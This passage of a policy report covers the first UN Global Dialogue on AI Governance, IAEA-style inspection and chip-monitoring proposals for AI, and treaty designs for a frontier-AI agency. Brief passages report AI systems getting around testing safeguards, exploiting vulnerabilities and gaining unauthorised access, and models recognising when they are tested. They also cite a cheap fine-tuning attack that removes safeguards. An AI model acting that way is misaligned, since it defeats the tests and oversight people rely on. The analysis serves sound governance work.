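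The delegations' own statements suggest that even the agreement on human rights is limited. *Dialogue as Governance* (Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns, 2026), published on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, compares several of them. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI "grounded in international human rights law". The Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did Japan or Türkiye.

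Uruguay was on both sides of this divide, because its delegation also delivered the Group of 77's statement. A bloc that large tends to leave out whatever its members disagree about, so an omission from its statement is weak evidence of what each member thinks. A delegation may also leave human rights out of a short speech without opposing them. The Assembly had adopted resolution 79/325, which lists human rights among its subjects, without a vote.

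The three scholars thought commitments were most likely on access to AI technology and governments' ability to set conditions on that access. This subject came up repeatedly in the statements and fits the UN's work on development. By contrast, they found very little about which forum should keep AI from threatening peace or security.

### The complaint that it is only talk

Aneja and Gupta concluded that the Dialogue "remains exactly that: a dialogue". They argued that researchers, civil society and affected communities have documented many of AI's harms for years, so another place to discuss them adds little. They wanted the Dialogue to use this evidence to set clear expectations for companies and governments, including mandatory disclosures and enforceable "red lines" (uses of AI that nobody should allow).

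The Dialogue cannot enforce a red line under its current mandate. But some of Aneja and Gupta's other ideas, such as procurement standards and ways to report incidents, require no new authority. A regulator in a small country could use them without the approval of the largest AI powers.

Aneja and Gupta also objected that the Dialogue and the Panel's report rarely made clear who was responsible for the harms under discussion. They noted that warfare and domestic surveillance were largely missing. The Assembly had excluded military AI from the start, which explains the omission of warfare, but the mandate did not prevent participants from discussing domestic surveillance.

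Their third objection was to the assumption that more access to AI is always good for poorer countries. The co-chairs' phrase about capacity partly addresses this objection, since a country with its own experts is better able to reject a system that does not work, but it does not settle who profits when a government buys an AI system.

Civil society groups had hoped for a much stronger Summary. In July, five coalitions set out their requests in the *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) from the Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies, rights groups, academics and investors. The coalitions wanted the co-chairs to make a precautionary approach the baseline for AI development, and to call for bans or moratoria on systems such as biometric mass surveillance and AI that meaningfully increases the threat from chemical or biological weapons. The four areas of convergence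 include neither a precautionary approach nor a ban.

The coalitions also complained that they had few opportunities to talk directly with governments, and that women and Indigenous Peoples were poorly represented. Some of their requests for 2027 would be easy to meet, such as telling speakers about panel changes at least two weeks ahead. Others would take more work, including further regional consultations and help with visas.

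Participants at a separate meeting right after the Dialogue asked for more openness about how the organisers set the agenda and use submissions, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The next co-chairs could largely meet this request by publishing a list of the main proposals and what they did with each.

The South Centre was more concerned about money. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) called AI "first and foremost a development issue" and warned that poorer countries could become dependent on foreign systems trained on their own national data. It asked governments to carry out their existing commitments, with financing and measurable progress. By the standard the South Centre had set in April, the Geneva session was at best a partial success, because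 governments discussed a global agenda but the Dialogue had no money or computing power to distribute.

The main defence of the Dialogue is that every state has a seat. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* reports that supporters see the UN as the only platform where all countries can help shape global governance. This matters most to the 118 countries outside the earlier AI initiatives. For many of them, the realistic alternative to a weak UN forum is a stronger one they cannot join. The Center on International Cooperation also valued the formally equal terms on which countries meet at the UN, but admitted that universal membership makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum that every country will accept.

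Countries can take part in the Dialogue only if they can send a delegation, and at least 30 UN members sent none to Geneva. Chatham House had warned in 2025 that alternating the meetings between Geneva and New York could create financial, travel and visa barriers for some participants.

Aneja and Gupta described the United States as absent from the Dialogue or on its margins. "On its margins" may be more accurate, because the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* lists a speaker, Katy Strickland, as "representing the United States". A forum that relies on universal participation loses a good deal when the leading producer of AI models does not participate fully.

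The Assembly never meant the Dialogue to enforce anything, so it is fairer to judge it by whether its discussions lead governments to agree on something they can use. The first session ended without such an agreement.

### The next session

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, back-to-back with a UN forum on science, technology and innovation. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea as co-chairs, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. El Salvador co-chaired the first Dialogue, so a country from Latin America and the Caribbean has held one of the two posts both times.

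Williams and Cha have a harder job than López and Tammsaar, the first co-chairs, who could simply record that views differed. As well as writing a summary, Williams and Cha must hold consultations in which governments try to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. The UN General Assembly did not specify what should happen if governments cannot agree. The results will feed into the September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, when the Dialogue's future is also in question.

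Some of the preparation has started, and by November the Panel was publishing its first thematic briefs. The Center on International Cooperation urged the new co-chairs to use the Panel's work to guide the consultations. The civil society coalitions want Williams and Cha to attend the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting on internet policy that falls about midway between the two Dialogues. As a larger change, Aneja and Gupta proposed permanent regional forums with the money and authority to help set the Dialogue's priorities.

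Child protection is probably the easiest subject for a common understanding, since the first co-chairs already singled it out. Costa Rica's proposal also has a reasonable chance, because governments can agree on shared terms without agreeing on how strict their laws should be. Common baselines for frontier AI would be much harder to agree on, since governments would also have to decide who checks that developers meet them.

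## How the IAEA inspects and what carries over to AI

People who want AI developers checked often have nuclear inspectors in mind. On 16 September 2026 Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian-Lebanese diplomat nominated by Tonga for UN Secretary-General, urged governments to regulate AI like nuclear weapons. She also wanted the United States and China to agree on the technology's future, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), but she did not propose an inspectorate. In November Guterres repeated his call for common verification methods, this time at the Security Council, and asked for independent oversight. He named nuclear energy among the technologies that people trust because their makers have to answer for them, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

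Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who heads the IAEA, is less keen on global control of AI. He doubted that anyone could govern what happens in Russia, China and the United States all at once. In an interview for RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), he said he preferred a few common criteria, and work with the leading companies to secure minimum guarantees. Arab News' *Who are the candidates running for UN secretary-general?* (2026) reported that he was also running for Secretary-General.

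To judge these views, it helps to know what IAEA inspectors do, and much of it is bookkeeping.

### Declaring and counting nuclear material

Safeguards are the IAEA's system of declarations, accounting and inspections. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a government first declares all its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. It must also send the IAEA early design information for new facilities, as Whitlock (2024) explained. Inspectors use the designs to work out where someone could remove material and where to put cameras.

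The operator of each facility keeps accounts of its nuclear material. If a plant starts the year with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg, it should have 40 kg left. The operator measures what is there, and inspectors check the records and take their own measurements. Any gap between the expected and measured amounts is called "material unaccounted for". A small gap does not prove theft, because no measurement is exact.

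Inspectors need to know how much missing material would matter, so the IAEA uses a "significant quantity". Its glossary, quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, defines this as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Both figures allow for material lost during manufacturing. Inspectors aim to detect a diversion of weapon-ready plutonium within about a month.

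Accounting works less well at very large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also seal containers, install cameras, study satellite images and swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material. In some places they share the work with regional bodies, such as the joint agency of Argentina and Brazil.

### From a missed inspection to the Security Council

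Each year the IAEA publishes its conclusions about the states it inspects, and what it can conclude depends on the access each state has agreed to. With the widest access, it can conclude that all of a country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. With less access, it can conclude this only about the material that the country declared. In India, Israel and Pakistan, its conclusions for 2024 covered only particular materials and facilities, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. In China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, they covered only selected facilities, under agreements those states had offered voluntarily.

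If a state keeps inspectors from doing their work, the IAEA's Director General tells the Board of Governors, which has 35 member countries. The outgoing Board designates 13 of them for their advanced nuclear technology, with at least one from each region. All the IAEA's members elect the other 22 for two-year terms, and at least five of those seats go to Latin America and the Caribbean. No country has a veto on the Board, so a simple majority can find a state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council.

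The Board has just taken Iran through these steps. It found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites later that month, and Iran suspended cooperation. Iran has since let inspectors into some undamaged sites but not the bombed ones, and has not updated its reports on nuclear material. In June 2026 the Board demanded access and an account of Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium, but stopped short of a referral, according to Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). Grossi said in Anadolu's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu* that, by mid-September, inspectors had made only one visit to an Iranian site in more than six months.

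On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) described Council action as unlikely because China and Russia, which both have vetoes there, had voted against the referral. Iran's ambassador argued that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". In November Iran was still rejecting unlimited inspections, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from the state broadcaster Press TV.

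Under its statute, the IAEA can withdraw technical help from a country, ask for the return of equipment it has supplied and suspend the country's membership rights, but only the UN Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member. After the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Council in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it did not comply. Similar inspection reports can therefore lead to sanctions in one decade and no action in another, depending on whether the Council's permanent members agree.

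Inspectors can still give warnings when they lose access. In September, the IAEA told governments that it "could not verify the status" of the sites Iran had closed to it. Such a warning is useful even if nobody acts on it. An AI inspectorate on the same model would have similar limits. The IAEA has no power to close a reactor, whereas OpenAI's leaders wanted their proposed authority to be able to restrict deployment.

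### Forty years of added powers

The IAEA began with much weaker powers than it has now. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the agency's first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, applied only to research reactors and small power reactors. Inspectors saw only what a state had agreed to submit, often equipment it had bought from abroad.

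Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The treaty did not require the five recognised nuclear powers to accept inspections.

The new system still depended on honest declarations. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme while they were checking its declared material. In response, the Board approved a Model Additional Protocol in 1997, an extra agreement under which a state gives the IAEA more information and lets inspectors into more places at short notice. NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards* explains that this gives inspectors better tools for checking that a country has no undeclared nuclear material. States can decline to sign one. By around 2021, 136 states had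 Additional Protocols in force, just over two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements. The IAEA said at the time that its funding had not kept up with demand for inspections.

Belfield found this history encouraging because an AI agency could also start small and gain powers as governments came to trust it. That seems right about the politics, but the slow pace is a problem. The IAEA needed 40 years and a serious failure to get good tools for finding what states had not declared. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the computing power used to train frontier models has been doubling about every six months.

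### Significant quantities and compute thresholds

In AI, the closest equivalent to a significant quantity of nuclear material is a compute threshold, the number of calculations in a training run above which special rules apply. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations, ten times as many, until the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. Belfield saw 10²⁶ as the emerging standard for closer scrutiny.

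In both cases, officials measure an ingredient because they cannot easily measure the danger itself. But 8 kg of plutonium will be as useful to a bomb-maker in ten years as it is today, whereas a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers more models as developers spend more on training. As training methods improve, models below the threshold can also do what once required a run above it. Belfield expected governments to raise the threshold over time so that it covers only a few frontier systems. That would limit the number of models covered but leave out more of the efficient ones.

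Developers can also stay under a compute threshold on purpose. Ansari lists four loopholes that other researchers have identified. A developer can improve an existing model with a short extra round of training, use a large model to teach a smaller one, enlarge a model after the main training run, or give a finished model more computing power each time it answers a question.

Experts dispute the nuclear figure too. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the significant quantities for weapons-usable material should be about eight times smaller, which would be 1 kg for plutonium. The IAEA has worked with a disputed number for decades, so a compute threshold does not have to be perfect to be useful. However, a wrong threshold may matter more in AI. Safeguards cover all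 of a country's declared plutonium, and the significant quantity mainly determines how thoroughly inspectors look, but a developer who stays below a compute threshold may escape the extra rules.

### How many chips a large training run needs

A threshold helps an inspector only if a run above it is hard to hide. A simple formula gives the number of chips that a developer would need:

chips = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × time)

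Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a developer achieves in practice. A 100-day run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 29,000 chips if each has a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at 40% utilisation. At that rate, each chip completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), and dividing 10²⁶ by that figure gives the number of chips.

The chip in this example is roughly as fast as Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Nvidia's newer B200 performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the same numerical precision. The table also shows what happens if better algorithms halve the operations needed for an equally capable model.

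| Chip | 10²⁶ operations | Half as many operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ operations per second (about an H100) | 29,000 chips | 14,500 chips |
| 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second (about a B200) | 12,900 chips | 6,400 chips |

Faster chips and better algorithms both shrink the data centre needed to train a model, but only better algorithms can bring the run under the reporting threshold. A developer with faster chips still performs 10²⁶ operations and has to report the run. Better algorithms could produce an equally capable model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which the developer would not have to report.

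A developer could also use fewer chips by taking longer. With B200s, better algorithms and a whole year, it would need only about 1,800. A B200 uses up to about a kilowatt of electricity, so these chips would draw roughly 2 megawatts before cooling, compared with 13 megawatts for the 12,900 chips in the table. Such a facility would be much harder to notice among ordinary data centres.

The largest training runs are far easier to find than smaller ones. Belfield cited a projection that a frontier run in 2030 could use 2 × 10²⁹ operations and 5 gigawatts, about as much power as the largest nuclear plants produce. Inspectors who look for large concentrations of chips could therefore find the leading developers quite well. They would do worse at finding a developer who reaches the same abilities a few years later with much less hardware, and that developer's model could still be harmful even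 if better ones existed by then.

### What inspectors could check today

Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI chips and rated how ready each one is. Governments could use some now. Others need some engineering ("near-term"), still need research, or are speculative. The table applies some of these methods to questions an inspector might ask.

| Question | Method | Readiness |
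|---|---|---|
| Is there a large computing facility here? | Electricity use | Now, but only roughly |
| Who rented a large number of chips? | Cloud companies' billing records | Now, one company at a time |
| Are the declared chips in the building? | On-site inspection | Now |
| Is a chip in the country where it should be? | Timing its replies to a signal | Near-term |
| How many operations has a chip performed? | A secure meter on the chip | Needs research |
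| Did the developer train the model as it declared? | Verifiable training records | Needs research |

An inspector could already walk into a declared data centre and count the chips. Such inspections take a lot of staff and show only what is there on the day, so annual visits could miss an entire 100-day training run.

Electricity use provides a continuous but crude check for AI training, because long training runs draw a lot of power for weeks. Infrared images can also reveal the heat from an undeclared data centre. But climate simulations also draw a lot of power, and Ansari found no published study of how often this method would raise a false alarm. Combining power readings with data on network traffic works better. In one set of tests, software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. However, nobody in those tests tried to disguise the training, as someone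 breaking a treaty would.

Checking a chip's location is nearly practical. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,500 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could cover the world and would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The method could show that a chip has left the country that was allowed to import it, but not what the chip is doing.

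Inspectors are further from being able to verify training records. Researchers have proposed that chips save regular snapshots of a model during training, with a digital fingerprint of each one. Inspectors could then repeat a small part of the training and check whether the results match. They would need a computing cluster that both sides trust, and nobody has yet worked out a procedure that is both efficient and provably secure. Companies already keep training records, but inspectors have no reliable way to tell whether the records are complete. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' self-reported figures.

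A meter on the chip would be the most direct way to check compliance with a compute threshold. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, and the chip's owner could interfere with them. Leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, which would then take another four years to become widespread enough for inspectors to rely on. If work had started when Ansari's paper came out in April 2026, that point would have come between late 2031 and 2034.

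By then it may be harder to persuade or compel chipmakers to install them. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories worldwide made advanced chips, so a rule about chip design could work. Ansari expects production to become less concentrated. Developers are also learning to train models across distant sites over ordinary internet connections. Start-ups have done this with models of up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), which is still small for a language model. If the method works for much larger models, inspectors can no longer count on finding all the chips in one building.

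Ansari did not think monitoring equipment had to be unbreakable. The IAEA's seals can be broken, but inspectors can then see that someone has opened the container. Similar equipment for AI chips would only need to make cheating visible, which is much easier than making the equipment unbreakable.

### Is verification "practically impossible"?

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks governments are unlikely to create an IAEA for AI. He said in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) that calls for a comprehensive ban are politically understandable, but that verifying one would be "practically impossible". He pointed out that states may keep their most advanced work secret and that AI has a huge number of users. The technology also has civilian and military uses, spreads quickly and can be part of almost any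 other system.

These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could verify a ban on AI in general, which was the proposal Kozyulin had in mind. They are weaker against an agreement limited to the largest training runs. Inspectors would need to watch perhaps a dozen companies and the places where those companies keep their chips. They would not have to watch every user, just as the IAEA does not watch everyone who uses electricity from a nuclear plant.

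Secrecy is the hardest of Kozyulin's objections to answer. A government that trained a model in a military data centre could keep inspectors out, and electricity use would not reveal what the chips were doing. Ansari rated the tools that could reveal this as needing research. For now, inspectors could check declared civilian data centres reasonably well but could not assure one great power that another was not running a secret project.

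### Physical material and copyable software

Critics of the nuclear analogy often say that AI is software. If someone steals plutonium, the material accounts will eventually show a gap. But a trained model is a file that a thief can copy without removing the original, so an inspector would find nothing missing.

Belfield replies that this is true of the finished model but not of the process that produces it. Frontier training needs expensive chips and a lot of electricity, and inspectors can monitor both, much as they monitor the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The AI chip supply chain also has unusually few manufacturers. Many steps in making the chips have only one to three, while goods with both nuclear and other uses, which nuclear suppliers agree to control, have between 6 and 59 each.

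This answer is convincing until training ends. After that, an inspectorate would depend on developers to guard their models, and Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company was yet secure enough to stop criminal groups or dishonest employees. Some developers also publish their models for anyone to download, and no inspector can recall those copies.

Chips are also harder to inspect than nuclear material. Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, but a chip that helped train a dangerous model in March can run weather forecasts in June, and an inspector who examines it then will see nothing unusual. Good records therefore matter even more for AI than for nuclear material, but inspectors cannot yet verify them.

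### States and companies

The IAEA makes its agreements with states, which have to make sure that inspectors can get into nuclear plants, including the many owned by companies. Its system is therefore relevant to AI, where private companies develop most leading models. Belfield estimated that frontier AI rules would need to cover only five to ten of the largest companies. Grossi drew on the IAEA's experience with the Russian state-owned company Rosatom when he suggested working directly with AI developers.

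Companies do have more to lose from an inspection. A visitor who learns how a developer trains its models could leave with knowledge worth billions of dollars, which a rival government would also want. Some monitoring could avoid this risk. In one proposal Belfield describes, an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared training run cannot answer in time, so the auditor learns that the chip is in use but not what it is working on.

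It would be harder to settle which countries have to accept inspections. The NPT puts the heaviest obligations on states without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose what to show inspectors. The United States and China produce most of the notable AI models. An AI agency that copied the nuclear arrangement would therefore inspect most closely the countries that build very few of them, and would see only what the United States and China chose to show. Brazil and Chile would have little reason to join unless they got something in return, such as access to chips.

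### Disagreement about the danger

Another common criticism is that governments agreed that nuclear weapons were dangerous when they founded the IAEA in 1957 but still disagree about AI. Belfield replied that the leading states already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security. He admitted that scientists did not yet agree, especially about future models, but expected tests by government AI safety institutes to provide the missing evidence.

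Events since then support only part of this reply. The UN Panel shares the concern, but test results may not settle the argument, since models can recognise when they are being tested. A government can also take the danger seriously without wanting an international body to check its companies, and the United States opposed even the UN Panel.

The nuclear precedent was also less orderly than the criticism suggests. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. According to one study that Hatz reviewed, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The same study concluded that the NPT became possible only when the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. By then the IAEA had existed for 11 years.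 Governments can evidently set up an agency before they agree on strict limits, though it will be fairly weak until they do.

This history is a warning against any AI plan that would lock in one country's lead. A system that makes access to advanced chips depend on inspections could look like such a plan to China as long as the United States and its allies control the supply.

### The IAEA's own record

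Belfield wrote that most assessments consider the IAEA very successful at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring compliance. He disagreed with some critics who think it is a poor model because it has failed at its own job. By his count, 178 of the UN's 193 member states belong to the agency.

The IAEA's best-known failures had different causes. In Iraq, inspectors missed a secret programme because they had no good way to look beyond declared sites. In North Korea, they noticed in 1992 that the plutonium figures were inconsistent, and the Board reported the country to the Security Council the following year. Other governments could not agree on a response that worked, and North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Better monitoring technology would help an AI agency find secret programmes, but it would not help governments agree on how to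 respond.

Hatz argued that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it helps to know why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Material accounting, for example, cannot keep track of a model that anyone can copy, but it could work for chips. Governments could give each advanced chip a serial number and record where it goes, from the factory until its owner scraps it. Ansari rated such a registry as near-term, so governments could begin building one long before they agree on who should inspect data centres.

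## Designs for an agency that sets and enforces standards

Inspectors can report a breach only if a rule exists, and their report changes little unless other governments act on it. Proposals for a stronger AI agency differ over who writes the rules, who checks compliance and what happens after a breach. Some include trade penalties against the country responsible, while others include powers to stop a dangerous project directly.

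### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) set out an early design in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Under jurisdictional certification, an international body certifies that a country's regulation meets a standard and leaves the inspection of companies to that country. The scheme covers only civilian AI and has four steps:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards through a new International AI Organization.
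2. Each country writes the standards into law, and its own regulator checks developers.
3. The organisation examines the country's laws and regulator and decides whether to certify it.
4. If a country fails, certified countries restrict trade with it.

Governments might accept this design more readily than IAEA-style inspections because foreign inspectors would not need to see a developer's models. But a certificate would be only as reliable as the national regulator behind it.

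Trager and colleagues' design borrows from civil aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. In aviation, ICAO audits how well each country supervises its airlines, but it cannot ground a plane, so the pressure comes from other countries. In May 2021 the US aviation regulator decided that its Mexican counterpart did not meet ICAO's standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until September 2023. Because their regulator's failings limited their business, the airlines had a good reason to want their government to fix the problem.

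Under the conventions of the International Maritime Organization, a UN agency, the country where a ship is registered certifies that it is safe, but port officials in other countries can still inspect and detain it. They need this power because owners can register ships in countries with lenient supervision. An AI developer could also move to a lenient country, so a government that imports AI might want to test some models itself, even if the exporting country holds a certificate.

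FATF's anti-money-laundering reviewers assess whether a country has the right laws and, separately, whether those laws work. FATF then publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses, and for the worst cases it asks its members to take countermeasures. Banks elsewhere scrutinize transactions with listed countries more closely or avoid them. An AI certifier would need to assess both laws and their effectiveness, since a government can pass a good AI law without hiring anyone to enforce it.

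Certified countries would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and they could also stop exporting AI chips to that country. Certification could require a country to apply both restrictions, so staying outside would become more costly with each new member.

Export controls on chips would be easier to enforce than import bans because so few companies make chips. A customs officer cannot tell by looking at a car part whether an uncertified AI model helped to design it, so importers would need paperwork from their suppliers. The bans would also have to comply with World Trade Organization rules, which allow exceptions for health and security but still leave a lot of room for disputes.

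A bigger difficulty is that trade restrictions hurt small countries more than large ones. If the United States lost its certificate, Barbados would have to give up many of the leading models, whereas the United States would lose almost nothing if it stopped buying AI products from an uncertified Barbados. The threat of restrictions is therefore weakest against the countries that matter most for frontier safety, unless a large group of importers acts together.

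### Belfield's agency and chip agreement

Belfield's design also relies on trade, but mainly trade in chips, and it starts with national law. A developer would notify its government before a frontier training run, and later might have to submit a risk assessment or get approval. It would also have to protect its models from theft, report on its large data centres and share the results of safety tests. A regulator could eventually block a model's release. A company that refused to cooperate would not be allowed to accumulate the chips needed for a frontier run.

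An International AI Agency would then harmonize and monitor the national systems. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, a dual role like the IAEA's.

The Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would penalise states without a certified regulatory system by barring them from importing advanced AI chips. A veto at the UN Security Council could not block this penalty if exporters had to stop deliveries as soon as a country lost its certificate.

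The penalty would take effect slowly, however. A country would keep the chips it already had and would fall behind only as those aged and others bought better ones. The penalty would also have less effect on a country that can make its own advanced chips.

Belfield wants governments to build all this gradually. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would run the first evaluations and strengthen their international network. Governments would negotiate safeguards at AI summits, then start monitoring and try out data centre audits. Meanwhile, exporters would start a registry of advanced chips and later add security features to the chips. Belfield thinks building these institutions could take years or decades.

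The network he described in 2024 consisted of institutes from ten countries and the EU's AI Office. None of the ten countries is in Latin America or the Caribbean, so the region's governments would probably join an agency after others had written its first rules.

His fourth institution is a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies to train frontier models at heavily secured sites. Belfield argued that this could be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to large technology companies or rival national projects. But the partnership is hard to reconcile with a neutral agency. The agency would have to judge whether the leading member's regulation was good enough, and that member would also have a great deal of control over the chip supply.

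### The conditional AI safety treaty

A treaty could also regulate dangerous AI projects directly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023 and proposes a new treaty. Under that treaty, states would set a compute threshold, and any developer that wanted to exceed it would face audits of its model, its protection against theft and its risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the process and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

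A pause is a more direct response than a trade ban and could stop a training run within days, whereas a chip embargo might take years to have much effect. But the network would have no police force, so the government where the developer works would still have to enforce the pause.

The threshold determines who has to submit to audits, and proposals differ widely. Scholefield and colleagues found that most international proposals set lower thresholds than national laws do. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggested 10²¹ operations, Tolga Bilge 10²³, Trager and colleagues 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵. The table shows the hardware each figure implies, assuming chips about as fast as Nvidia's H100 running at 40% of their top speed.

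| Threshold (operations) | Where it appears | Chips needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil | Less than one (a single chip takes 29 days) |
| 10²³ | Bilge | 29 |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and colleagues | 290 |
| 10²⁵ | PauseAI; EU AI Act | 2,900 |
| 10²⁶ | US executive order, now revoked | 29,000 |

At the lowest threshold, a university laboratory with one good chip could fall under an international treaty. That threshold would have covered GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which by Belfield's figures took about 2 × 10²¹ operations to train. A country that builds no frontier models therefore has a strong interest in where negotiators set the threshold.

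Some proposals set further thresholds. Bilge would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10²³ operations, and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵. The upper limit is only slightly above the 2 × 10²⁵ operations that Belfield gives for GPT-4, released in 2023.

The figures would also need regular revision as algorithms improve. Miotti and Wasil wanted governments to review the threshold in Geneva at least once a year. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler thought revisions might be necessary every couple of months. No parliament can ratify treaty amendments that quickly, so states would have to let a technical body change the threshold.

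It is harder to decide whether a model that crosses the threshold poses an "unacceptable" risk. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI safety institute, which said in 2024 that evaluations could not certify that a system is safe. Much therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. The researcher Luca Righetti assumed that policymakers would have to show a model was dangerous, and wanted tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil wanted developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety".

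The most important question for a treaty to settle is whether the institutes must prove danger to order a pause or developers must prove safety to avoid one. With today's tests, the institutes could rarely order a pause under the first rule and might have to pause nearly every frontier project under the second.

Audits can also miss changes made to a model afterwards. Gomes cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which training a commercial model on ten examples, for less than $0.20, was enough to compromise its safeguards. Training on that scale uses too little compute for any practical threshold to catch.

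### The Call for Control

The proposals described so far came from researchers. On 21 September 2026, heads of government made their own request in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway led the initiative. The signatories wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained access to real-world systems without permission.

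They addressed three groups:

- **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
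- **UN member states** should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It should be able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The request to companies is slightly odd, because a company can test its own models but only a government can make testing mandatory. The request to the UN is cautious, because an institution that "enables" verification might only approve methods for others to use, and governments could "explore" creating it for years. Stubb was bolder in the accompanying announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), where he urged UN members to act so that such bodies would exist.

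States would meet when a model has a dangerous capability, rather than when its developer has used a certain amount of computing power. Capability is more closely related to the danger than computing power is, but it is harder to measure. Someone would have to define the dangerous capabilities, test models for them and announce when a model had one. The signatories did not describe any penalty or say what the meeting should be able to decide.

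The official launch list has 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission:

| Region | Signatories on 21 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Europe | Mette Frederiksen (Denmark), Kristen Michal (Estonia), Alexander Stubb and Petteri Orpo (Finland), Friedrich Merz (Germany), Kristrún Frostadóttir (Iceland), Micheál Martin (Ireland), Edgars Rinkēvičs (Latvia), Maia Sandu (Moldova), Rob Jetten (Netherlands), Jonas Gahr Støre (Norway), Pedro Sánchez (Spain), Ursula von der Leyen (European Commission) |
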